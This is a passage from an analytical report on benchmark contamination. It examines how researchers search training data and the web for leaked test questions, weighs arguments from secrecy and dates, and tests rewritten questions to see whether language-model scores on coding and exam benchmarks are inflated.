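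In the Pile, Riddell and colleagues found solutions to 3.6% of MBPP tasks and 12.2% of HumanEval tasks. In the Stack, they found solutions to 20.8% and 18.9%. The Stack's developers had already removed text that matched either benchmark, but their filter missed these solutions.

StarCoderBase, a model with 15.5 billion parameters trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP tasks it had seen solutions to and 33.8% of the other 396. These are the two accuracies in the inflation formula, measured for once on a real model that nobody had contaminated on purpose:

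0.792 × 33.8 + 0.208 × 71.2 = 41.6%.

If StarCoderBase would otherwise have done equally well on both groups, exposure added 7.8 points to its score.

The seen tasks could have been easier, since simple functions appear in more programs. Riddell and colleagues checked this with CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which contained solutions to only two of those 104 tasks. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so the tasks were if anything harder than average. This is good evidence that exposure helped StarCoderBase. This check does not work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 tasks with solutions in the Pile also had solutions in the Stack.

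A solution can appear in training data without its question. One MBPP task is to find the closest number smaller than n, and its solution returns n − 1. StarCoderBase failed this task even though its training data contained at least ten similar programs. Riddell and colleagues suggest that code this simple is hard to connect with any particular description.

### Checking the matches by hand

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched StarCoder's training data for 83 software engineering benchmarks in Python, Java and C or C++. A program flagged a benchmark item and a training file as a pair if their Jaccard similarity, measured on two-token sequences, was above 0.7. Eight people with programming experience then labelled about 6,700 flagged pairs, with two judging each pair independently.

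Fewer than 30% of the flagged pairs were real duplicates. For one Java benchmark of code reviews, all 1,330 flagged pairs were false alarms. The rate of false alarms depends on the search method, but these results are a good reason to read the matches before reporting contamination.

On average, 4.8% of the items in a Python benchmark had leaked, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. The Python average falls to about 2% without QuixBugs, a set of 40 buggy programs that had leaked completely because the training data included a copy of its GitHub repository. The paper also lists a rate of 10.8% for APPS, a set of programming problems, but its count of 108 leaked items out of 10,000 gives about 1.1%.

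Many of the leaks came from repositories where people store their solutions to problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. Students also post their coursework on GitHub, so solutions to programming assignments could enter training data in the same way. Multiple-choice answers seem less likely to, because students have little reason to keep a list of letters in a code repository.

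StarCoder's 7-billion-parameter version solved 4.4% of the leaked APPS test problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others, which Zhou and colleagues describe as a score 4.9 times higher. But these percentages would be consistent with only 45 leaked problems, six of which the model solved once in three attempts. The researchers also did not check whether the leaked problems were easier.

They found far fewer leaks in HumanEval and MBPP than Riddell and colleagues did, although both teams searched Python code from the Stack. This is probably mainly because they compared each item with whole files. A ten-line solution in a file of several hundred lines has little in common with the file as a whole, so the pair falls far below the threshold. Riddell and colleagues had avoided comparing whole files for this reason. Their figures include some false alarms, since they did not require a person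 to confirm each match.

### The same task in other words

An even broader search includes any training example that sets the same task, whatever its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this with the published training data of Olmo 3 in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched all the data from the later tuning stages, but only a random 1% of the pretraining data. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the training texts closest to each test question, and used a language model to judge whether these were duplicates. A match counted if it set the same task as the test question, set a more general one, or supplied the key idea for solving the question.

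Every MBPP task had at least one such duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because they did not search everything and the judge missed some duplicates. The judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the unrelated pairs in a hand-checked sample. With at least 100 candidates for each problem, that rate could produce several false matches. The team therefore had a stronger model review every match the judge accepted, but some of the Codeforces matches may still be wrong.

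For MBPP, a rate of 100% is not very surprising. One task is to flatten a nested list, an exercise that might appear in almost any Python course. A model trained on such exercises has learned some programming, so it seems odd to count all such training as contamination.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried to measure the effect of such practice by rewriting half of the MBPP tasks and fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the new versions. Accuracy rose by 9 points on the original versions of those tasks and by 7 on the other half, although with about 210 tasks in each half, differences of this size could partly be luck. Accuracy on HumanEval also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%. These gains look more like a general improvement at short Python tasks than memory of particular answers. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not rise on a related test, which gives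 more reason to distrust the MuSR score than the MBPP score. However, the related test was so hard that the model scored little better than guessing with or without the extra training.

The table shows how much the definition of a match matters. All figures are percentages of the benchmark's tasks.

| What the search looked for | Where | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the task | The Pile | 0.0 | 0.0 |
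| A near-duplicate file, confirmed by people | StarCoder's training data | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| A perfect match for the solution | The Pile | 3.6 | 12.2 |
| A perfect match for the solution | The Stack | 20.8 | 18.9 |
| An example that sets the same task | Olmo 3's training data | 100 | Not searched |

Exercises that test the same points as a multiple-choice Python quiz are probably common in training data and on the web, even if the quiz's exact wording is rare.

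### What developers check and disclose

Developers can search their own training data even if they never publish it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes such a search for the exam questions used to test the model. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, took three random 50-character stretches from each question, and treated the question as contaminated if any appeared in the pretraining data. It then scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower score.

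Reporting the lower score was a sensible precaution. But this search would usually miss a reworded question, and OpenAI did not check the smaller reinforcement learning dataset. The exams did not include the Carnegie Mellon questions, so the report gives no overlap figure for them.

Developers of more recent models tend to describe how they remove test questions before training. Ettinger and colleagues, who built Olmo 3, wrote a tool that samples n-grams from each training document at regular intervals and looks for them in the benchmarks. They used it mainly on the 100-billion-token stage after pretraining, because research suggested that models memorise the most near the end of training. They set the tool's threshold by reading many of its matches and judging how well it had worked.

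Spiesberger and colleagues nevertheless found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find it only because the team had published its data, and there is no reason to think unpublished data sets are cleaner.

Spiesberger and colleagues also rebuilt the published filters of several developers and ran them on the duplicates they had found. The table gives the percentage of duplicate pairs that each filter would have removed.

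| Filter | Codeforces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, runs of 13 words or tokens | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, stretches of 50 characters | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| These and three other methods combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

The developers designed these filters to catch copies, so leaving in other people's exercises on flattening a list is not a fault. But a developer's statement that it removed test questions from its data is almost no evidence that it also removed reworded versions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that tolerates small changes in wording, lists 36 benchmark questions that only the tolerant search flagged. One of them, about direct and alternating current, appeared on a web page in slightly different words.

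When developers filter training data, they search for the benchmarks they plan to report, as the Olmo team did with its own evaluation suite. A university instructor's forty-question quiz on Python loops is not among these benchmarks, so a model could pass every check its developer runs and still have trained on the whole quiz, including the answers.

Published overlap figures give outsiders little help, because none of the companies in the 2025 transparency index provided them adequately. The new disclosure laws do not require these figures. California asks for a high-level summary of the data sets' sources or owners, the kinds of data they contain and their approximate size. The European Commission's template, published in July 2025, goes further and asks developers to name large public data sets and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by amount of content.

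Neither law gives anyone a way to check whether a particular quiz question was in the training data. An outsider might learn from the European list that a developer had scraped a big tutorial site such as W3Schools, but not which pages the developer kept. A small course website would probably not be on the list.

### Searching the web instead

When the training data is secret, researchers often use the web as a stand-in. The largest test of this approach for multiple-choice questions is *BenchMarker*, from February 2026. For each question, the toolkit sends the stem and the correct answer to Google, and GPT-5 judges whether any result contains the question exactly or almost exactly. A page that only states the relevant fact does not count, so a tutorial on the `**` operator would not match a question about it.

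To test the method, a researcher searched for 229 questions by hand in four search engines. A second researcher repeated 50 of these searches, and the two agreed on 84% of them. GPT-5's verdict matched the human one 71% of the time, while always giving the same verdict would have matched at most 54% of the time. Its precision was 0.86, meaning that 86% of the questions it flagged were online, but the published figures imply that it found only about 56% of the questions that people had found.

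A rule that flagged any question for which Google returned a result did slightly better than GPT-5, so most of the errors came from the search results. Google's API returns only some of the results a person sees when searching. Other search services did worse, with accuracies of 54% for Brave and 58% for Tavily. Searching published training sets for the exact stem also agreed less well with the human searches.

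The researchers then checked up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 benchmarks. They found 45% of the MMLU questions and 24% of the MMLU-Pro questions online. Another audit, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), flagged only 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions, using Tavily and a stricter rule based on runs of eight words. These two estimates for MMLU differ widely from each other and from the 27.7% that Xu and colleagues found in DCLM-baseline.

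Questions from student exams were online more often than questions that crowd workers or language models wrote for a benchmark. Many of the exam questions were on flashcard and tutoring sites, where students share them as study aids. Programming quizzes come from similar sources and are probably just as exposed, though the toolkit's developers did not test it on a code benchmark.

### Whether the found questions are easier

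Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions that *BenchMarker* found online and 75% on the rest. If the whole gap were due to exposure, exposure would have added 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 points to the MMLU score. The true effect could be larger, because the search missed many online questions, some of which are in the comparison group. Based on the error rates from the 229 test questions, about 86% of the found group and 36% of the rest would actually be online. A 20-point difference between online and offline questions would then appear as a 10-point gap.

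But part or all of the gap may have causes other than exposure. Students copy the questions that come up most often, and those tend to be about basic facts. Models also do well on basic facts, because textbooks and encyclopedias repeat them. "What does the `**` operator do?" is likely to be on a flashcard, and a model would answer it correctly even if it had never seen the flashcard. If students also share more questions in the subjects where models are strongest, the found group will score higher without any memorisation.

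The other benchmarks support this caution. Models scored higher on the found questions in only four of the 12, and in one of those, HellaSwag, almost no questions were online. In the other eight, models did slightly worse on the found questions. Exposure should not make a model worse, so the lower scores must come from other differences between the two groups of questions or from chance.

The toolkit's developers also estimated each question's difficulty with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that takes each test-taker's ability into account. By this estimate, the questions that had been found were easier on average. However, the test-takers were the same ten models, and a question they had all memorised would look easy, so the method cannot separate easy questions from remembered ones. Results from students who had not seen the questions could help separate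 them, as could results from a model trained before the questions appeared online, much as Riddell and colleagues used CodeGen-NL.

Removing the found questions from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of the ten models. GPT-5's average fell from 87.8% to 87.0%, about as much as when the same number of random questions were removed (87.1%). This is reassuring for someone who only wants to choose between those models, but it does not show that the scores are accurate. If all the models had learned from the same flashcard sites, their scores would rise together without changing the ranking.

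Models can also do worse on problems whose solutions are online. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AICrypto*, tested 17 models on 150 hacking-competition challenges, each of which requires breaking a flawed encryption program. Official solutions to 85 of them were online. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of those and 68% of the other 65, and nearly all the models showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the results. But organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, in which case the difference in difficulty could hide some inflation.

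### When the questions have been rewritten

*AICrypto* also has 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. It is one of the few question sets similar to a computing exam for which a search for copies has been published. The questions came from university exam papers and from public practice sites such as Sanfoundry and Studocu. Experts rewrote every question and its options, changed the numbers in calculations and shuffled the answers.

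The researchers then searched for each question with DuckDuckGo, took the top ten results and measured the overlap with the closest one. The median overlap was zero. Based on matching runs of five words or tokens, 12 of the 135 questions had an overlap above 30%, including four above 50%. Based on runs of seven, six questions were above 30%, including three above 50%.

Low overlap is to be expected after experts have reworded everything. The search confirms that the new wording is mostly not online, but the original questions still are, and the models may have trained on them. Training on one version of a question can raise the score on another, as with the reworded MMLU questions. Changing the numbers in a question is a better defence than rewording it, because a remembered answer to the old calculation will be wrong. This does not help with questions about concepts, whose answers stay the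 same however they are phrased.

OpenAI's o3 answered 132 of the 135 questions correctly, while the best of three doctoral students in cryptography answered 127 with access to a textbook. The search cannot show whether the practice sites contributed to o3's lead.

### What to infer from a hit or a miss

A match in published training data is the strongest evidence an outsider can get that a model was exposed to a question, provided someone has read the match and confirmed that it contains the question and not just a few import lines. The match doesn't show how much the model remembers. A single copy early in pretraining may have no measurable effect, so the next step is to compare scores on seen and unseen questions and check that the two groups are equally hard.

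Finding a question on the web is weaker evidence than finding it in the training data, because the page may have gone up after the model's training text was collected. The researcher needs to know when the page was published, for instance from an archived copy, and whether the site allows crawlers. Even if the page was available to crawlers in time, the developer may have filtered it out. An early date makes exposure plausible, so researchers should not describe the question as unseen, but it does not establish that the model trained on it.

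If an exact search of all of a model's training data finds nothing, it rules out word-for-word copies of a question but not a copy with a renamed variable. Searching a single public web crawl rules out even less, because a question missing from one crawl may well be in another. Xu and colleagues found 13.5% of their MMLU sample in one crawl from early 2025 and 9.0% in the next.

Failing to find a question on the web is the weakest result of all. In the sample used to test *BenchMarker*, over a third of the questions that the toolkit did not flag were online. Search engines also cannot index most pages behind a login, where many courses keep their quizzes. Models may still have been trained on those quizzes, because a developer may have licensed them or a student may have posted them elsewhere under another title. Savelka and colleagues relied on a failed search of this kind when they assumed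 that models had not been trained on the Carnegie Mellon questions. An instructor who has kept an exam paper secret has a better argument, but it depends on the paper's history and not on the search.

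## Arguments from where and when the questions were written

In many studies, researchers run no search or other test for contamination. Instead, they cite the history of their questions, or the model's mistakes, as evidence that the model is unlikely to have seen the questions in training. Each such argument combines a fact with an assumption that is harder to check.

| Argument | Fact | Assumption |
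|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The university never published the exam | Nobody else published it, and the developer used only published text |
| Unpublished answers | The examiners never released the key | Nobody else worked out the answers and posted them |
| Date | The questions appeared after the training cutoff | The cutoff is accurate, and no earlier version of the questions existed |
| Restricted access | Only people with permission can open the questions | None of them copied the questions to an open site |
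| Pattern of errors | The model gets easy questions wrong | A model that had trained on the test would get them right |

The intended conclusion is always that exposure did not inflate the score. The facts are usually true, so the arguments depend on the assumptions.

### Secret exams

*CodeApex* (Fu, Chai and colleagues, 2023) took 250 multiple-choice questions from university final exams in programming, data structures and algorithms. The exams were strictly confidential, which the researchers said greatly reduced the chance that a model's training data contained the questions.

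They sorted the questions into 90 about concepts, 99 that require reading code and 61 that need several steps of reasoning. They also rewrote questions with several correct answers so that each had only one, and translated the Chinese originals into English. Each model answered with zero, two or five solved examples in the prompt. The main results use each model's best score of the three, which slightly inflates every model's score.

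On the Chinese version, GPT-4 scored 66.8% when it gave only an answer and 69.6% when it reasoned first. GPT-3.5 scored about 50%. The other models had at most 16 billion parameters and scored between 24% and 37% without reasoning, not far from the 25% expected from guessing. All these models are long out of date. Novice programmers scored 63.4% without books and 79.6% with them.

The questions in a secret exam paper may still have appeared elsewhere. One of the sample questions in *CodeApex* asks how many trees there are in a forest with 25 nodes and 15 edges. Every tree has one more node than edges, so the answer is 25 − 15 = 10. Any data structures course could include this question, and an examiner could have taken it from a textbook. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their data "might unintentionally include web-crawled content".

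One student may remember only a few of the exam's questions, but a class can reconstruct much of the exam from memory and post it for the next year's students. The wording would differ from the original, but Yang and colleagues found with MMLU that intensive training on reworded questions can raise a model's score by 30 points or more.

Fu and colleagues then released the questions on GitHub but withheld the answer key. Researchers test a model by submitting its answers to a website, which returns the accuracy. The secrecy argument therefore applies only to models whose training ended before the release. For later models, the argument is that nobody published the answers. This is weaker, because any competent programmer could solve the questions and post the solutions.

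A marking website can also reveal the key if it reports accuracy to one decimal place and accepts unlimited submissions. Each of the 250 questions is worth 0.4 points, so someone could change one answer at a time and watch the score. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. If it stays the same, two options remain, and one more submission shows which is correct. Finding the whole key therefore takes at most about 500 submissions, two per question.

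Testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its provider. This doesn't affect the score in that test, because the model has already finished training, but the provider could train its next model on the prompts, including the answers to any solved examples they contain. The terms of service determine whether the provider may do this, so researchers who want to reuse a secret test should check them first. Researchers can't control whether students paste exam questions into a chatbot.

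### Exams without a published key

UNED, a Spanish distance-learning university, runs an entrance course for people over 25. For *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams*, Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024) collected 1,003 multiple-choice questions from the course's 2009 to 2022 exams, including 63 on computer science. They describe contamination as minimal because UNED does not usually release the answers, which only the teachers of each course have.

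Other people can work out the answers even when the key is withheld, and private academies that prepare students for the exam have a good reason to do so. In a preliminary web search, the researchers occasionally found PDFs of the exams with the right answers highlighted in pen, mostly from such academies. Software that extracts text from a PDF may lose the pen marks, in which case the model would see the question without its answer. The researchers found no systematic collection of solved exams, but they acknowledge that they did not measure the level of contamination.

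They did compare the exams with a public test. They gave 12 models the UNED questions and 2,822 questions from MMLU on similar school subjects. Because some questions had three options and others four, they corrected for guessing with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level).

Random guessing gives a kappa of 0 and a perfect score gives 1. The table shows some of the results in English.

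| Model | UNED exams | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 across the 12 models. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that contamination may affect all models similarly, or that the UNED exams may be indirectly contaminated too, for example because some questions recur from year to year.

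The correlation cannot show how large the inflation is, because adding 0.1 to every model's MMLU score would leave it unchanged.

If the models had memorised many MMLU answers, one would expect them to do worse on the private UNED exams, but the best models did equally well on both and the weakest did better on the private ones. Memorisation may have inflated the MMLU scores only slightly, or the UNED questions may be easier, which the researchers consider possible.

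### Questions newer than the model

In March 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, the programmer Horace He reported on Twitter that it had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 but none out of ten recent ones.

Luck can't explain this. If GPT-4 had been equally likely to solve old and new problems, the chance of all ten successes falling among the ten old problems would be one in 184,756. The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but they would have to be much harder to produce this split. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 had trained on solutions to the old problems, although the contrast does not show whether it had memorised those exact solutions or learned from very similar problems.

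He used dates to compare two groups of problems. Researchers more often use dates to argue that a single score is free of contamination, as Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk (2024) did in *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations*. Doctors in Poland take these exams to qualify as specialists. Each has 120 multiple-choice questions with five options, and the pass mark is 60%.

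The doctors had taken the exams between 2018 and 2020, but the Polish medical chamber did not publish them until 3 April 2023. Pokrywka and colleagues tested three OpenAI models:

| Model | Training data up to | Exams passed, out of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | September 2021 | 0 |
| gpt-4-0613 | September 2021 | 184 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | December 2023 | 222 |

The researchers conclude that the first two models had not trained on the exams, because the models' training data ended before the exams were published. They consider it unlikely but possible that the third model had seen the answers. The chamber had put the exams in compressed archives, with the questions in one file and the answers in another as a list of numbers and letters, so a model would have had to connect the two.

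The argument works for the official files, but Pokrywka and colleagues acknowledge that doctors could have discussed the questions online after taking the exams. The date that matters is therefore when the first candidate saw a question, which for all of these exams was before the September 2021 cutoff. The Tübingen exam avoids this problem because ChatGPT took it on the same day as the students.

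A study should also give each model's full name, because "GPT-4" alone could mean the version whose training data ended 19 months before the exams were published or the one whose data ended eight months after. Even with an exact version name, the researcher has to trust the developer's stated cutoff.

Finally, a new exam can contain old questions. Examiners often reuse questions from earlier years or change only the numbers, so a question may have first appeared long before the date on the exam.

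### Questions behind a login

Some of the Carnegie Mellon questions that Savelka gave to GPT-4 may have been behind a course login. A login keeps out web crawlers, but students can still copy the questions to a study site.

Concept inventories are usually better protected. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Cybersecurity Concept Inventory* (Poulsen, Herman and colleagues, 2021) describes a concept inventory as a validated test that lets instructors and researchers gauge what students have learned about a subject. Unlike an ordinary exam, it has to remain usable for years so that researchers can compare different groups of students. A leak would ruin those comparisons, so its owners have a strong reason to keep the questions private.

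The best-known inventory for programming is the SCS1, which tests what students know after a first course. *Toward Predicting Success and Failure in CS2* (2020) describes the test's 27 questions, each with five options. Each of nine topics, such as loops, arrays and recursion, has one question about definitions, one about tracing code and one about completing code. The code is pseudocode, so students can take the test whatever programming language they have learned.

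This design would suit tests of language models well, because it separates knowledge of rules from tracing, which ordinary quizzes often mix. But the inventory is freely available to educators, and its security depends on all of them keeping it private. The 2020 study adapted it to Python for the researchers' own students. Each adaptation could also leak, and a search for the original pseudocode might not find the leaked version.

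Researchers have tested models on inventories in cybersecurity. Poulsen and colleagues developed one with 25 questions, each with five options, and put it on an online platform for students. Although 574 students started it, the final data came from 354 at 29 institutions. Most could earn extra credit for completing it. The paper prints one question in full, about how to make data flow in only one direction between parts of a network.

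Shan Huang and colleagues later gave this inventory and a more advanced one to five models, according to UMBC Center for AI's *Talk* (2025), the announcement of a seminar about the work. OpenAI's o1 did best, scoring 92% on the first and 72% on the more advanced one. The announcement does not explain how the researchers protected the questions before the test or when sending them to the models.

The 92% corresponds to 23 correct answers out of 25. Huang and colleagues interpret the results as showing strong knowledge of the basics and weaker performance in more technical situations. That is plausible, but greater exposure to the first inventory would produce the same difference. Hundreds of students have opened that inventory online, so a login alone does not rule this out.

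### Mistakes on easy questions

Another argument is that a model that fails easy questions cannot have memorised the test, because a model that had memorised it would get even the easiest questions right.

GPT-4's results on *CodeApex* could support such an argument, although Fu and colleagues do not make it. GPT-4 got 82% of the multi-step questions right but only 55% of the questions about reading code, which the researchers considered simpler. Novices without books scored about 67% and 66% respectively. Memorized answers would not explain such a low score on the simpler questions.

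This rules out memorisation of the whole test, but contamination is rarely that complete. The model in the first worked example, which had seen a fifth of a 530-question test, would make about 154 mistakes, 148 of them on questions it had never seen. Many of these mistakes could be on easy questions, even though exposure would have inflated its score by 6 points.

The assumption can also fail for questions that the model did see. The model that Bordt and Pawelczyk trained on four copies of each planted question still got many of them wrong. A wrong answer therefore does not show that the question was absent from the training data.

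The kinds of mistakes a model makes can be more informative than how many it makes. Huang and colleagues read o1's reasoning and found overgeneralisations and logical inconsistencies that students also show. On those questions, o1 was probably trying to work out the answer rather than recalling it. But this is not evidence of how it reached its correct answers, which determine its score.

Faulty answer keys are a better test for memorisation, and Gema and colleagues used them this way with MMLU. The Polish exams may include one by accident. On the radiology exam from autumn 2020, the three models scored 14%, 18% and 16%, below the 20% expected from guessing. On the spring exam of the same year, both versions of GPT-4 scored 74%. The questions can hardly have become so much harder in six months, so the answer key probably did not match the questions.

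If the mismatch was in the published files, the result is evidence that the newest model had not memorised that key, because the model would otherwise have scored far above chance. But if the researchers' software misread the files, it has no bearing on contamination.

### A comparison with private code

Few studies check whether secrecy or a late date affects scores. *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, by Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, checks this for finding security flaws in programs. That task is not a multiple-choice test, but the same arguments apply.

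The public examples were 100 known flaws in open-source Java projects. The private ones were 35 flaws in Teamscale, a commercial product with over 1.7 million lines of code. The company that makes it had never published the code or the flaw reports. The researchers sent the code only to model providers that had contracts with the company.

For each flaw, the researchers gave a model the files that programmers had later changed to fix it. The model had to name the methods (named blocks of code) that needed fixing, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it included at least one method the programmers had changed. They tested two models from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google.

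Average precision, the share of the models' flaw reports that were correct, was 56% on the public code and 34% on the private code. The average share of known flaws that the models found also fell, from 67% to 45%. Every model did worse on the private code, and the drop in precision was statistically significant for four of the five.

One would expect this if the models had trained on the public projects and the reports about them. But the private flaws all came from one product, written by one team, and may have been harder to find. The researchers grouped the flaws into two broad types to make the comparison fairer, but the public and private groups do not match well. All 46 public flaws in the "access control" group involve path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file name containing ".." to reach a forbidden folder. The private group was broader, so its flaws may have been less familiar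 to the models even if they had never seen the public code.

Dozono and colleagues also divided the public flaws by date. The models did worse on the 19 flaws recorded from 2023 onwards than on the 81 older ones. Few of the differences were statistically significant, however, and the researchers call the result inconclusive. They point out that a flaw may have been in a project's code for years before anyone reported it. A model could therefore have trained on the faulty code even if the report was new, just as it could have trained on an old question reused in a new exam.

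The date split also has a simpler problem. Only one of the 19 newer flaws dates from 2024, while the models' cutoffs range from October 2023 to October 2024, so most of the newer flaws were probably public before most of the models' cutoffs. The split compares older flaws with somewhat newer ones rather than flaws from before and after the cutoffs, so it barely tests the date argument. Even a correct split would have been a weak test with only 19 flaws in one group.

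Scores were about 20 points lower on the private code but no lower on the private Spanish exams. These results are compatible, because inflation may differ between tasks and neither study matched the difficulty of its public and private material. They are a reason not to assume that a private test will produce a lower score, or that a lower score on one measures contamination.

### What a study should disclose

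Readers can check an argument based on the questions' history only if researchers report that history. For each question, they should report who wrote it, whether it came from an older exam or a textbook, and when the first student saw it. They should also report how many people have taken the exam, whether candidates could keep the paper, and who has had access to the answer key. "Confidential" and "not publicly available" are too vague, because they could describe either an exam that five teachers have seen or one that a thousand students have taken, and the first is much less likely to have leaked.

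Researchers who argue from dates also need to report the exact model version, the developer's stated training cutoff, and the date of the test. If the model had web access or the provider updated it during the study, they should say so. They should name the service that received the questions and state whether its terms allowed the provider to train on them. If they plan to publish the test, they should give its release date so that others know which later models the argument does not cover.

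Publishing every question may ruin a secret test, but researchers can publish the results for each question under a number, along with student scores where they have them. If 30 of the test's 250 questions later turn up on a tutoring site, the test's owners can announce the numbers of those questions, and anyone can recalculate the old scores without them. Student scores would also let readers check whether those 30 questions were easier than the rest.

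## Rewriting the questions and comparing scores

Researchers can test a model for contamination even if its developer hasn't disclosed the training data. A common method is to alter each question so that it requires the same knowledge but no longer matches the version the model may have been trained on, and then compare the model's scores on the two versions. The scores should be about the same if the model worked out the original answers, and lower on the altered questions if it memorised them. However, the score can also fall because the altered questions are harder.

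### One question altered five ways

The list question from the start shows the usual changes. Its program adds each letter to the front of a list with `insert(0, x)`, so it prints c, b, a (option D).

| Change | Altered question | If the model remembers the answer | If it traces the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded stem | "What is the output of this code?" | Chooses D only if it still recognises the question | Chooses D |
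| Renamed variables | `letters` becomes `items`, `result` becomes `out` | Chooses D only if it still recognises the question | Chooses D |
| New number | `insert(1, x)`, which prints a, c, b, now option B | Chooses D, the old answer | Chooses B |
| Shuffled options | c, b, a moves from D to A | Chooses D if it remembers the letter, A if it remembers the text | Chooses A |
| Replaced option | D now reads "None of the others" | Cannot find the text it remembers | Chooses D |

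Changing the number is the most informative test because a model that has memorized the original answer should choose one particular wrong option, D. But a model that has only seen similar exercises may also choose D. Replacing the option is less decisive because a model that has memorized the letter D will still answer correctly, as will one that has memorized "c, b, a" and detects that it is missing.

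Changing a number in a question usually changes the correct answer, so the researcher needs a new answer key. This is easy for code, because the researcher can run it to get the new answer. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026) describes a system that does this after changing names and constants in real projects. Questions about concepts usually have no numbers to change.

### How large a drop has to be

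The model answers the same questions in both versions, so what matters is how many results change and in which direction. Let b be the number of questions that go from right to wrong after rewriting, c the number that go from wrong to right, and n the total. The drop is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If rewriting makes no difference, each changed result is as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The sign test, also called the exact McNemar test, gives the probability that tossing a fair coin b + c times, once for each changed result, would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

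Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 original questions right and 140 of the rewritten ones, a drop of 5 points. If 15 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction by chance is about 4%, just below the usual 5% threshold. If 25 went from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, the drop is still 5 points but the probability is 15%, so luck is a reasonable explanation. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only the two scores.

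The table shows how large a drop on 200 questions must be to pass the 5% threshold.

| Results that change | Least uneven split that passes | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 worse, 1 better | 4 points |
| 20 | 15 worse, 5 better | 5 points |
| 40 | 27 worse, 13 better | 7 points |
| 60 | 39 worse, 21 better | 9 points |

Some results change only because a model's replies vary. Asking the original questions twice gives an idea of how many.

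In the first worked example, exposure raised a score by 6 points, or 12 questions out of 200. If rewriting removed all of that gain and another 10 results changed in each direction by chance, the split would be 22 to 10. That is almost exactly at the threshold, so a test of this size would miss the inflation about half the time.

### A rewritten replacement for MMLU

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) combined three of these changes in *MMLU-CF*, a large benchmark intended as a contamination-free alternative to MMLU. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites, removed duplicates and badly formatted items, and had GPT-4o rate the difficulty of the rest. From these they picked 50,000, favouring fairly hard ones, and kept only those that three language models rated highly for quality.

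Next, they reworded each question, shuffled its options and, with 50% probability, replaced a random option with "None of the other choices". They published 10,000 questions, kept another 10,000 hidden, and ran the tests on the hidden set themselves. Computer science is the largest subject, with 13% of the hidden questions. GPT-4o scored 55.5% on it, its lowest score in any subject.

GPT-4o scored 73.4% overall on the hidden questions, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. The models' ranking also changed, with Qwen2.5 72B rising from fifth place on MMLU to second and Llama 3.3 70B falling from third to sixth. Some of these differences may be because the MMLU scores came from different sources and test conditions.

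Most of the 14.6-point gap has nothing to do with rewriting, as the scores at each stage show. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0 | 71.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU-CF before rewriting | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| Reworded | 78.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Reworded and shuffled | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| Reworded, shuffled, one option replaced | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

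For GPT-4o, 8.2 points of the gap existed before anyone rewrote a question, at least partly because the new questions are harder. Rewording and shuffling together lowered the score by 1.9 points, and replacing options lowered it by 4.5. If the replacements were spread evenly across the four options, they removed the correct answer from about one question in eight. For those questions alone to account for the 4.5-point drop, accuracy on them would have to fall by 36 points.

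Zhao and colleagues assume, without testing it, that rewording does not affect people. Processing the questions can also introduce errors. One published question about the advantages of electron beam welding offers "absence of porosity", "welds are clean", "distortion less" and "all of these". The answer key gives "welds are clean", although "all of these" looks like the right answer. A model that knows the subject would lose a point on this question even if it had memorised nothing.

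The same three changes lowered GPT-4o's score more on MMLU than on the new questions. This is better evidence of exposure to MMLU than the gap between scores on the two benchmarks, because it accounts for how much the changes lower scores in general. That general effect may still differ between easy and hard questions.

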